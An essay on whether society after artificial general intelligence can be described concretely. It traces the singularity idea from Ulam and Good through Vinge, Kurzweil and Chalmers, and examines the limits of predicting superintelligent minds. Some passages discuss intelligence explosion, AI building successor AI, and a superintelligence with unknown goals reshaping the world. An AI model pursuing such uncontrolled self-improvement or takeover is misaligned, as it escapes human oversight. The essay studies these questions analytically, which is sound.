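# How concretely can society after artificial general intelligence be described?

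## What makes a description of the future concrete

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to change society radically, and some expect this within a few years. Few of them describe the changed society in enough detail for others to prepare for it or to check the description later. Whether they could do better depends partly on AI and partly on how much anyone can know in advance about a society, which is an older question. Some of the difficulty is vocabulary, starting with the term "artificial general intelligence".

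Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Neither definition fixes an exact threshold, and researchers set different ones. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar at a well-educated adult. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence and let it do the work.

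By the autumn of 2026 the word AGI had become hard to use. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra that September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that AI had qualified as AGI several years before by some older definitions, but still lacked essential faculties by others. More evidence may not settle the matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that AGI behaves like what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, partly a term of praise, which rival camps each apply in their own favour.

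Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wants to drop the term "AGI". Its various definitions once seemed to describe roughly the same moment, but AI abilities have turned out very uneven, so the definitions may be met years apart. She would rather people named the milestone they mean, such as AI research that runs without humans, or AI that could supply its own energy and chips and so no longer needed people at all. The literature on the future society still uses the term, so it is unavoidable, but a claim about what happens "after AGI" has no agreed starting date.

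### Precision, evidence and picture

"Can anyone specify what society after AGI will look like?" combines three questions: can someone state the claim precisely, is there evidence for it, and can anyone picture living in the world it describes? People switch between these questions without noticing, but a description can do well on any one of them and badly on the other two.

Toner offers tenfold annual growth in civilisation's energy output as a vivid milestone for people who expect a radical transformation. The milestone is precise, and anyone with energy statistics could check whether it had been met. Five years of such growth would multiply output by 100,000, which is unlike anything in the history of energy use so far. But the milestone gives almost no idea of what a street or a working week would be like.

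A claim about society can have good evidence behind it and still be vague. Genewein and colleagues collect estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023 by one estimate, and about thirteenfold by another. They conclude from these figures, and from longer trends in hardware and algorithms, that the mental work today's AI can do will very plausibly become a cheap commodity, with consequences for job markets, education and politics, even if their numbers are wrong by several factors of ten. The evidence is strong for a claim about the 2030s, but the claim doesn't specify what the consequences would be. It would hold whether employment rose or fell, and they acknowledge that the effect on jobs depends on further assumptions.

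A description of the future can easily borrow a picture from fiction and still lack specifics. Genewein and colleagues suggest that superintelligent systems might form huge collectives of near-identical members that constantly share what they learn, and they compare this to the Borg in *Star Trek*. Anyone who has watched the series can immediately picture such a collective, and what happens to a human whom the Borg absorb. But the suggestion includes no dates or quantities, and its support consists of general facts about software, such as that people can copy it. Genewein and colleagues add that it is unclear what such societies would look like.

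More precise wording can fix vagueness, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count science fiction among the useful aids because it can give decision-makers a feel for breaks with the past that quantitative models struggle to capture. They also credit it with correctly anticipating some developments, including cyberspace. But a novel can give readers a clear picture of 2050 without showing how likely that future is.

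### What a claim rules out

A concrete description specifies who, what, how much and when, so that it rules out outcomes people would be able to recognise. For example, a forecast of at least ten millimetres of rain in Leeds on Tuesday is more concrete than a forecast of "changeable conditions", which almost any weather would fit.

A claim about society needs five parts before it rules out much. One is a subject, and with AI it matters a lot whether the subject is a machine or a society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

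The claim also needs a measure, because outcomes that sound nearly the same can have very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The claim needs an amount too, since "more" and "much" cover almost any change in the right direction, and a date, since there is no set time to check whether something has happened "eventually".

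Finally, a concrete description states its condition, meaning what has to happen first, in a form that people can check. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would work for AGI, according to The Decoder. An AI system must pass a suite of cognitive tasks that people typically perform, and then teams of people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point.

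Making a description more specific can also make it narrower. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pool many people's estimates of future events, have to write rules that settle whether AGI has arrived. These rules describe something narrower than most people mean by AGI. A narrower definition is easier to meet, so Sarma and colleagues suspect that the platforms' dates are earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. In an extreme case, OpenAI defined AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents mentioned in Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*. An accountant could check whether a system meets that definition, but it has hardly anything to do with thinking.

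### From "abundance" to median household income

The prediction that "AI will bring abundance" rules out very little, perhaps only permanent general poverty. It could describe a society where machines multiplied production tenfold and a few thousand families kept all of it, or one where wages stayed the same but medical advice and schooling were free.

The claim "AI will make the typical American household much richer" is specific about who gets richer. It rules out futures in which a few thousand families keep everything or ordinary households end up poorer. But it gives no amount or deadline. Based on figures in CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025*, the median household's income rose by 19% after inflation between 2013 and 2019, and by only about 2.5% between 2019 and 2025. A defender of the claim could count another 19% rise as "much richer", or could insist after a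 bad decade that the gains were still coming.

Suppose the speaker predicts that ten years after AGI, the median American household will have twice the income it has now. A rise of 19% or 80% would then show that the prediction was wrong. But people disagree about when the ten years start. By Huang's account they began in September 2026, so they will end in 2036. For those who think AGI is a decade away, they will end around 2046. "Income" is also ambiguous. It could mean income before or after tax, and twice as many dollars would buy less than twice as much if prices had risen.

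Here is an invented example of a claim with all five parts: if an AI system passes Legg's test by the end of 2030, real median household income in the United States in 2040, as the Census Bureau measures it, will be at least $175,000 in 2025 dollars. The figure for 2025 was $87,460, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The Bureau published the full data for that year in September 2026, in *Income in the United States* (2026), so on the same schedule anyone could check the claim in the autumn of 2041.

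Median income has to grow by about 4.7% a year to double in fifteen years. It has risen by about 56% since 1967, or less than 0.8% a year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. household income reaches a record high, but gains were uneven*. At that pace it would reach roughly $98,000 in 2040. At the pace of 2013 to 2019, kept up for fifteen years, it would still reach only about $135,000. If the condition holds and either of these outcomes happens, the claim is false.

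The claim still leaves much open, including what happens to households away from the middle. Income at the 90th percentile, the level that one household in ten exceeds, has risen by about 121% since 1967, more than twice the rise at the median. The claim could come true even if the poorest tenth gained nothing.

A less obvious difficulty is that the Bureau's headline figure covers only money income before tax, without benefits in kind, as the previous year's edition of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* explains. Free housing or medical treatment would not raise it, and neither would tax credits. Before tax, 2025 was the median household's best year on record, but ConsumerAffairs reports that 2020 and 2021 were better after taxes and credits, because of pandemic payments and temporarily larger credits. If a government shared out the profits of AI through the tax system,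 the claim could be false even though most households were twice as well off. Someone who cares about abundance might therefore prefer another measure, a choice that would never have come up with the original sentence.

### One sentence, four meanings

A reader who sees only the sentence "In 2040 the median American household has an income of $175,000 in 2025 dollars" cannot tell what kind of claim it is, and so cannot tell what would count against it.

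A description of the future may be a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date that someone can later check. The Decoder reported that Legg gives a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, meaning AGI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. If a forecaster gave the income sentence a 20% chance and it turned out false, that would be little evidence against the forecaster, who expected it to be false. To judge the forecaster, someone would have to collect many forecasts that have already fallen due and check whether about a fifth of those given a 20% chance came true. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such a record among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

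A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if stated assumptions hold. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. A reader who expects the trend to end can still accept these figures, because they follow arithmetically from the assumption. If the condition is never met, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Decision-makers may still need conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether any particular policy would change that chance.

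A scenario is a detailed course of events that its writers present as possible and consistent, though not necessarily as likely. In a scenario, the $175,000 has to fit with everything else. If most people in the same scenario have lost their jobs and own no shares, a critic can fairly ask where the money comes from. It is a weaker objection to call the whole scenario improbable, since every added detail makes a scenario less probable. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare responses to a crisis even while they disagree about how likely it is.

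The sentence may also belong to a vision, a description of a future that somebody offers as desirable. Stephen Cave's essay *Principles for a new utopianism*, which the DeepMind Institute published, is about such visions. It argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. In a vision, $175,000 is a target. Evidence that incomes are not moving toward it does not refute it, and may be a reason to act. A critic would have to give people a reason to want something different, such as today's income for half the working hours.

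## How the idea of the singularity developed

"Singularity" is the most common name for the moment when AI is supposed to change society beyond recognition. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that ordinary expectations about human affairs fail. Speed and depth are separate claims, and the writers who developed the idea added others about machines that design machines and about what anyone can know in advance. Whether anyone could describe society after a singularity depends on which of these claims the speaker is making.

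### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology in 1958, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article about his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept progressing faster and changing human life, so that history seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. He gave the idea one sentence, with no date and no cause except acceleration. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

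Both men knew that in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood. Such a function has no steady trend near that point, so it doesn't simply grow towards infinity. If von Neumann meant the phrase technically, he was talking more about unpredictability than speed, but one second-hand sentence is too little to tell whether he did.

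In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity, which he called an "intelligence explosion." His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

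Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This forecast had a threshold, a deadline and a rough probability, and anyone could see in 2001 that it had not come true. But it rules out almost nothing about society. Good's remark that the machine would be the last invention people need to make concerns who would do the inventing, and leaves open who would own the results or how everybody else would live. His reasoning also has a gap, which occupied later writers, because a machine that can design a better machine might make it only slightly better, or take a very long time.

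### Vinge's wall

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni*. He expected people to create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the resulting transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and Danaylov (2012) republished a scan of the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*.

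Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so he was more specific, adding that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw AI as only one possible route. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge so closely with their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.

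Superhuman intelligence is essential to Vinge's idea of the singularity. Without it, he expected only an excess of new technology that society never properly absorbed. If he was wrong, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. Very powerful machines would exist, but none would ever become aware.

Vinge also used the word "singularity" to mark the limit of what people could predict. He reported that writers of realistic science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations soon reached it. He could describe the month or two after the singularity only through analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary* (1995), he said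 he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge did not keep to this strictly. In the same interview he said that the mind of a person who lived for ten thousand years would have to keep growing, or it would repeat itself like a loop of tape. His 1993 paper describes superhuman minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves and exchange information far faster than speech allows. He was most definite about the years before the singularity, when he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs and leave truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. A labour economist could express those claims as statistics. They concern a period in which humans are still the most intelligent beings, so his reason for thinking we can't know what will happen doesn't apply to them.

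### Infinity, black holes and two kinds of growth

The mathematical and astronomical uses of the word suggest different futures. In mathematics, a singularity is often a point near which a function grows without limit. The function 1/x does this as x shrinks towards zero, where it has no value. Applied to history, this implies growth that keeps accelerating towards a particular date. It also implies that the formula will fail before then, because computing power and wealth can't become infinite. Something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, would have to limit growth first.

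Writers tend to confuse two features of a black hole. The singularity is at the centre, where curvature becomes infinite according to general relativity and the theory can no longer be used to make predictions. The event horizon is a surface of finite size around the centre, and no light escapes from inside it. Nothing physical becomes infinite at the horizon, and someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. Vinge's column referred to the centre, but the horizon limits what outsiders can see. Comparing the future to a horizon implies nothing about how fast change happens. People living through the change might understand each day as it came, even if nobody a generation earlier could have foreseen it. The comparison also makes the ordinary future sound more visible than it is, since people can only infer what 2040 will be like.

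An exponential curve has no singularity, although people often use "exponential" for any explosive growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out which growth laws do have one. If a quantity x, such as the world's computing power, starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its size (dx/dt = x), it follows the exponential curve x = eᵗ, which doubles at fixed intervals and is finite on every date. If it instead grows at a rate equal to the square of its size (dx/dt = x²), it follows the curve x = 1/(1 − t), an example of hyperbolic growth. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity at t = 1.

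In this table one unit of t is ten years, and both quantities start with the same size and the same speed of growth.

| Years from the start | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | no meaningful value |

Moravec found that any exponent above 1, not just 2, produces an infinity, though smaller exponents take longer. With an exponent of 1.1, the infinity comes at t = 10, or after a century on the table's scale. Growth can also be much faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. For example, one of his equations gives a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

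In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modelled how growth might change from exponential to something faster. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, their speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If both contribute, the curve looks exponential for a long time and then turns sharply upwards.

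If human work alone would double computer speed every two years, Moravec's combined curve is less than 1% above an ordinary exponential fourteen years before it reaches infinity, and more than 50% above three years before. A long record of smooth growth therefore can't show whether growth will become infinite.

Moravec thought his assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried several weaker assumptions. The infinity remained under many of them but disappeared when computer speed grew only in proportion to knowledge. Whether the word "singularity" fits in its mathematical sense therefore depends on how much each discovery helps researchers make the next one.

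### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His theory doesn't produce a single point at which this happens. He had already stated the core of the theory, the law of accelerating returns, in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004). Under this law, evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its rate of progress increases exponentially. He applies this to both living things and technology. In the 2005 book, he estimates that the rate at which people change their fundamental technical approaches doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year.

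He concludes from the ten-year doubling that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years adds up to about 14,800 such years over a century, and to about 20,000 if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. But nobody can measure a "year of progress", so nobody could establish in 2100 whether there had been 20,000 of them or 200. His forecasts about the price of computing are much easier to check, but they are about machines rather than society.

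Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, by 2029. He put the singularity in 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence built that year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Nothing about the growth curve makes a factor of a billion special. If machine intelligence doubled every year, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity in about 2035.

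In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates but changes the measure. He ties the singularity to a millions-fold expansion of people's own intelligence, once they have connected their brains to computers.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite and would only look like a rupture to people without enhanced brains. He also wrote that the trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that exponential curves have no knees. Any stretch of an exponential has the same shape as any other on a suitable scale, so people who drew the curve in 1950 would also have seen a bend near their own time. Critics of the singularity can get the mathematics wrong too. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) attacked it as the logical conclusion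 of exponential growth, although exponential growth never reaches a singularity.

### Three meanings that conflict

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted the uses of the word "singularity" into three schools in a blog post, MIRI (2007). He attributed a mild claim and a strong one to each school.

The school of *accelerating change* holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The strong version of this view is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

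People who hold the *event horizon* view expect smarter-than-human minds to make the future different in kind. Those who hold its strong form think nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being equally smart.

The *intelligence explosion* is the feedback loop Good described. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress no longer moves at the pace of human thought.

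Yudkowsky observed that the mild claims support one another while the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 and describes the resulting civilisation is making predictions about superhuman minds, which is impossible if the event-horizon claim is true. The forecaster also assumes that the trend will continue at the same rate, but human researchers produced that trend, and if an intelligence explosion replaces them with much faster ones, the predicted dates will be wrong. The strict event-horizon claim also conflicts with an intelligence explosion, because someone who expects minds to keep improving up to the limits of physics is already predicting something about what happens after the horizon.

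In the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book, Kurzweil concedes that it is difficult to see beyond the event horizon of the singularity, but in the same paragraph he forecasts a civilisation's computing power in 2099. He asks how human brains, which manage at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second, could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ will think and do that year. He answers that people draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. That is true, but physicists have equations for gravity that they have tested in many other places, and no one has anything comparable for civilisations.

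An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, matches the schools with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. But Vinge's 1993 paper draws on all three schools. It uses hardware trends to estimate a date, Good's feedback loop to argue for a fast transition, and the opaque wall for what comes afterwards. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Chalmers on the explosion

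The philosopher David Chalmers carefully set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon" as within decades, so a reader can accept every premise and still think Kurzweil's dates are much too early.

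The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't get a superhuman child by doing the same thing better. Chalmers expects that AI will come from a method that people can extend, such as a learning algorithm that programmers can improve or run on more hardware. A perfect copy of a human brain in software might not be extendible.

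Chalmers's last step also assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He lists such diminishing returns among the main obstacles. He also measures growth per generation instead of per year, so his argument alone does not establish whether growth is exponential, hyperbolic or slower than both.

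He distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines only think faster. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of a designer's working time. If machines that start at human speed take over the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. This is the mathematical singularity again, reached without machines cleverer than a human engineer, but it assumes that the designers never have to wait for a factory or an experiment.

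In a 2017 survey, machine-learning researchers judged how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of those who answered, 29% said likely or quite likely, 21% said about even, and 50% said unlikely or quite unlikely.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, a decision to forbid such machines, and a lack of interest in building them. The qualification makes the argument much easier to defend, but it sets aside some of what a person would most want to know about the future society, such as who decides whether these machines exist.

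### The present tense

In 2025 and 2026 well-known people in technology began to apply the word "singularity" to the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted in January 2025 that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side", and five months later his essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that humanity had already passed the event horizon. In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk claimed in the same month that it had arrived. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its beginning to 1 January 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity in "the foothills of the singularity".

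Altman's meaning is the easiest to identify. He described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point, which is the accelerating change meaning. In that sense the announcement contains little news, because an exponential curve has no point at which the singularity starts, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world was already in the early stages of the transition. Hassabis's image of foothills also suggests a gradual climb, with most of it still ahead. Musk's claim that the singularity had arrived isn't enough to show which meaning he intended. The Collisons gave an exact date, but it only helps if they also specify what changed on it.

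Clark probably means the intelligence explosion, since Anthropic's claims are about AI that builds AI. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude did most or all of the work in about 1% of the steps of developing its successor early in 2026, and in more than 25% later that year. If these figures are right, machines now do part of what Good described. An explosion would also require their contribution to make each further gain larger or quicker, which their share of the work doesn't measure. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic calls dramatically faster progress due to AI "imminent", but doesn't quite claim that it has begun.

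Vinge's event horizon fits these announcements worst. If it had been reached, superhuman minds would already be driving progress and forecasts would no longer work, yet the same companies use forecasts to raise money from investors. But Vinge (2005) did foresee the argument about dates. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrasted a "hard takeoff", over in a very short time, with a "soft takeoff" that lasts for years. He suggested that in a soft takeoff, people might disagree about exactly when the singularity began and ended. The disagreement in 2026 is equally compatible with a soft takeoff and with no takeoff.

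## The claim that nothing can be predicted beyond superintelligence

The event-horizon claim, that nobody can predict anything specific about a world shaped by minds smarter than ours, is the most serious objection to describing society after superintelligence. If the claim is true, better evidence and more careful wording won't help.

Vinge did not set out the reasoning in steps in his 1993 paper, but it comes to roughly this:

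1. Once superhuman minds exist, they will make the decisions that matter.
2. Nobody can predict the decisions of a mind smarter than their own.
3. Nobody who can't predict those decisions can predict what society will be like.
4. Therefore nobody can say anything specific about society after superhuman minds appear.

Part of Vinge's evidence was that science-fiction writers had run into futures they couldn't imagine, which by 1993 included even those with interplanetary civilisations. But a forecaster often doesn't need to know what a particular individual will do next, as a novelist does.

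The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's idea in 1998. According to his introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on a mailing list. In one post (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan imagined people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". He suggested that a science-fiction writer couldn't tell stories about that, but an economist might notice only a modest increase in national output.

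In his replies, Vinge observed that these commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had usually doubted that machines could reach human level at all.

### The result without the moves

The premise about smarter minds is partly right. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves without a machine's help.

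People who cannot predict a strong chess program's moves can still expect it to win. As they become more confident of the program's strength, they become surer of the final result but less sure of the next move. Being able to predict the result a smarter agent will achieve, but not its actions, is called Vingean uncertainty.

The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to measure players' strength, makes it possible to put numbers on this. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

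1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a gap of 800 points, for example between a club player rated 1,700 and a grandmaster rated 2,500, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99 points per game. Over a hundred games the grandmaster can expect about 99 points, perhaps from 98 wins and two draws. Even an onlooker good enough to guess each of the grandmaster's moves correctly half the time would have only about a one in a trillion chance of guessing forty in a row, but could predict the result almost perfectly by looking up the two ratings.

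Confidence about the result comes from knowing something about the process that chooses the moves, not from being unable to predict them. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks moves at random from those that look reasonable. An onlooker can't predict these moves either, but has no reason to think they will turn out surprisingly good, so the result is uncertain too.

Vinge also compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have general language and sciences of mind, so he saw little reason why they couldn't have a new kind of mind explained to them. Hal Finney, another participant, argued that a butterfly's instinct to avoid large creatures is a crude but working model of human behaviour, and that fleas and cockroaches have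 done very well around people without understanding anything about them.

Finney's examples show that a much simpler creature can get some predictions right. But natural selection shaped the instincts behind those predictions over a vast number of generations. People will have no such long process of trial and error with superintelligence. A butterfly also cannot tell by instinct that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow.

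Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he called "very credible" only the weaker claim that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and asked next why the change should take only a few years. Nine days later he dropped that question too, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", a claim that is compatible with many specific predictions.

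### Known and unknown goals

The chess prediction assumes that the grandmaster wants to win. If she has secretly bet on her opponent, an onlooker who doesn't know this will be almost certain of the wrong result. Greater skill would only help her lose more reliably. An onlooker who has no idea what she wants can predict only that she will probably get it, which doesn't rule out any outcome an observer could recognise.

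The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the people who build a superintelligence may know its goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Even a precise goal may not be enough to predict the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the 1998 debate, gave the example of a superintelligence that maximises the total amount of pleasure in the universe. Such a universe would be much harder to recognise than checkmate, because someone could be certain that the superintelligence would succeed and still be unable to work out what the result would look like.

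Chess is also a closed game, whose rules determine every legal move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for what a superintelligence could do in a society.

Someone who knows which side will win a chess game still knows little about the final position. White can win with most of its pieces still on the board, or after sacrificing nearly all of them. Questions about a future society are mostly like questions about what happens to the pieces. If a superintelligence's goal has nothing to do with household income, nobody can predict what households will earn just from knowing that it will achieve the goal.

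The prediction also depends on a large gap in ability. The expected score between equally rated players is 0.5. If several superintelligences of similar strength want incompatible things, an observer could know all their goals and still not know which will succeed.

### Limits, shared aims and stable outcomes

Even if nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will decide, parts of the future might still be predictable, because some facts don't depend on those decisions and others may be the same whatever those minds decide.

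The clearest predictions come from the laws of physics. Michael Nielsen, a physicist in the 1998 debate, proposed starting with what can be ruled out. If relativity is right, for example, no intelligence can send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People may therefore discover further limits on future technology without any new physics. Vinge had once suggested that any goal humans can state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen's examples showed otherwise.

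Chaos also limits what superhuman minds can predict. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the example of a pinball that bounces between disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after twelve bounces an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so greater intelligence doesn't help. Where society behaves like the pinball, this limits what a superintelligence could plan, but human forecasters can't predict it either.

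One objection is that today's physics may be wrong. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to Arbital who point out that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although people in both centuries were equally human. They also ask why our generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. The objection is weaker in well-understood fields, since even an arbitrarily smart chemist should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. It is much stronger in human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another.

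Nielsen called the constraints he had listed "arguably not so interesting" and was not sure that anyone could say much about future institutions. The speed of light delays any phone call to Mars by several minutes, but it doesn't rule out any tax system.

We can predict somewhat more from common instrumental aims, because agents with very different goals may need the same means, such as energy and raw materials. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. From its superconducting cables they could infer that it moves electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent competitors instead, he expected economic rationality to explain some of their behaviour.

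These claims about the unknown plans of superhuman minds are specific, and the reasoning behind them is plausible, but they concern resources more than people. A civilisation that captured a thousand times as much energy as ours could include ten billion comfortable people or no people at all.

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that the future might have only a few stable outcomes. He called this the "track hypothesis", because once events were on a track towards one of these outcomes, they would follow it to the end. People will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and it will have the power to make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each of them, without having to predict the decisions that lead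 there.

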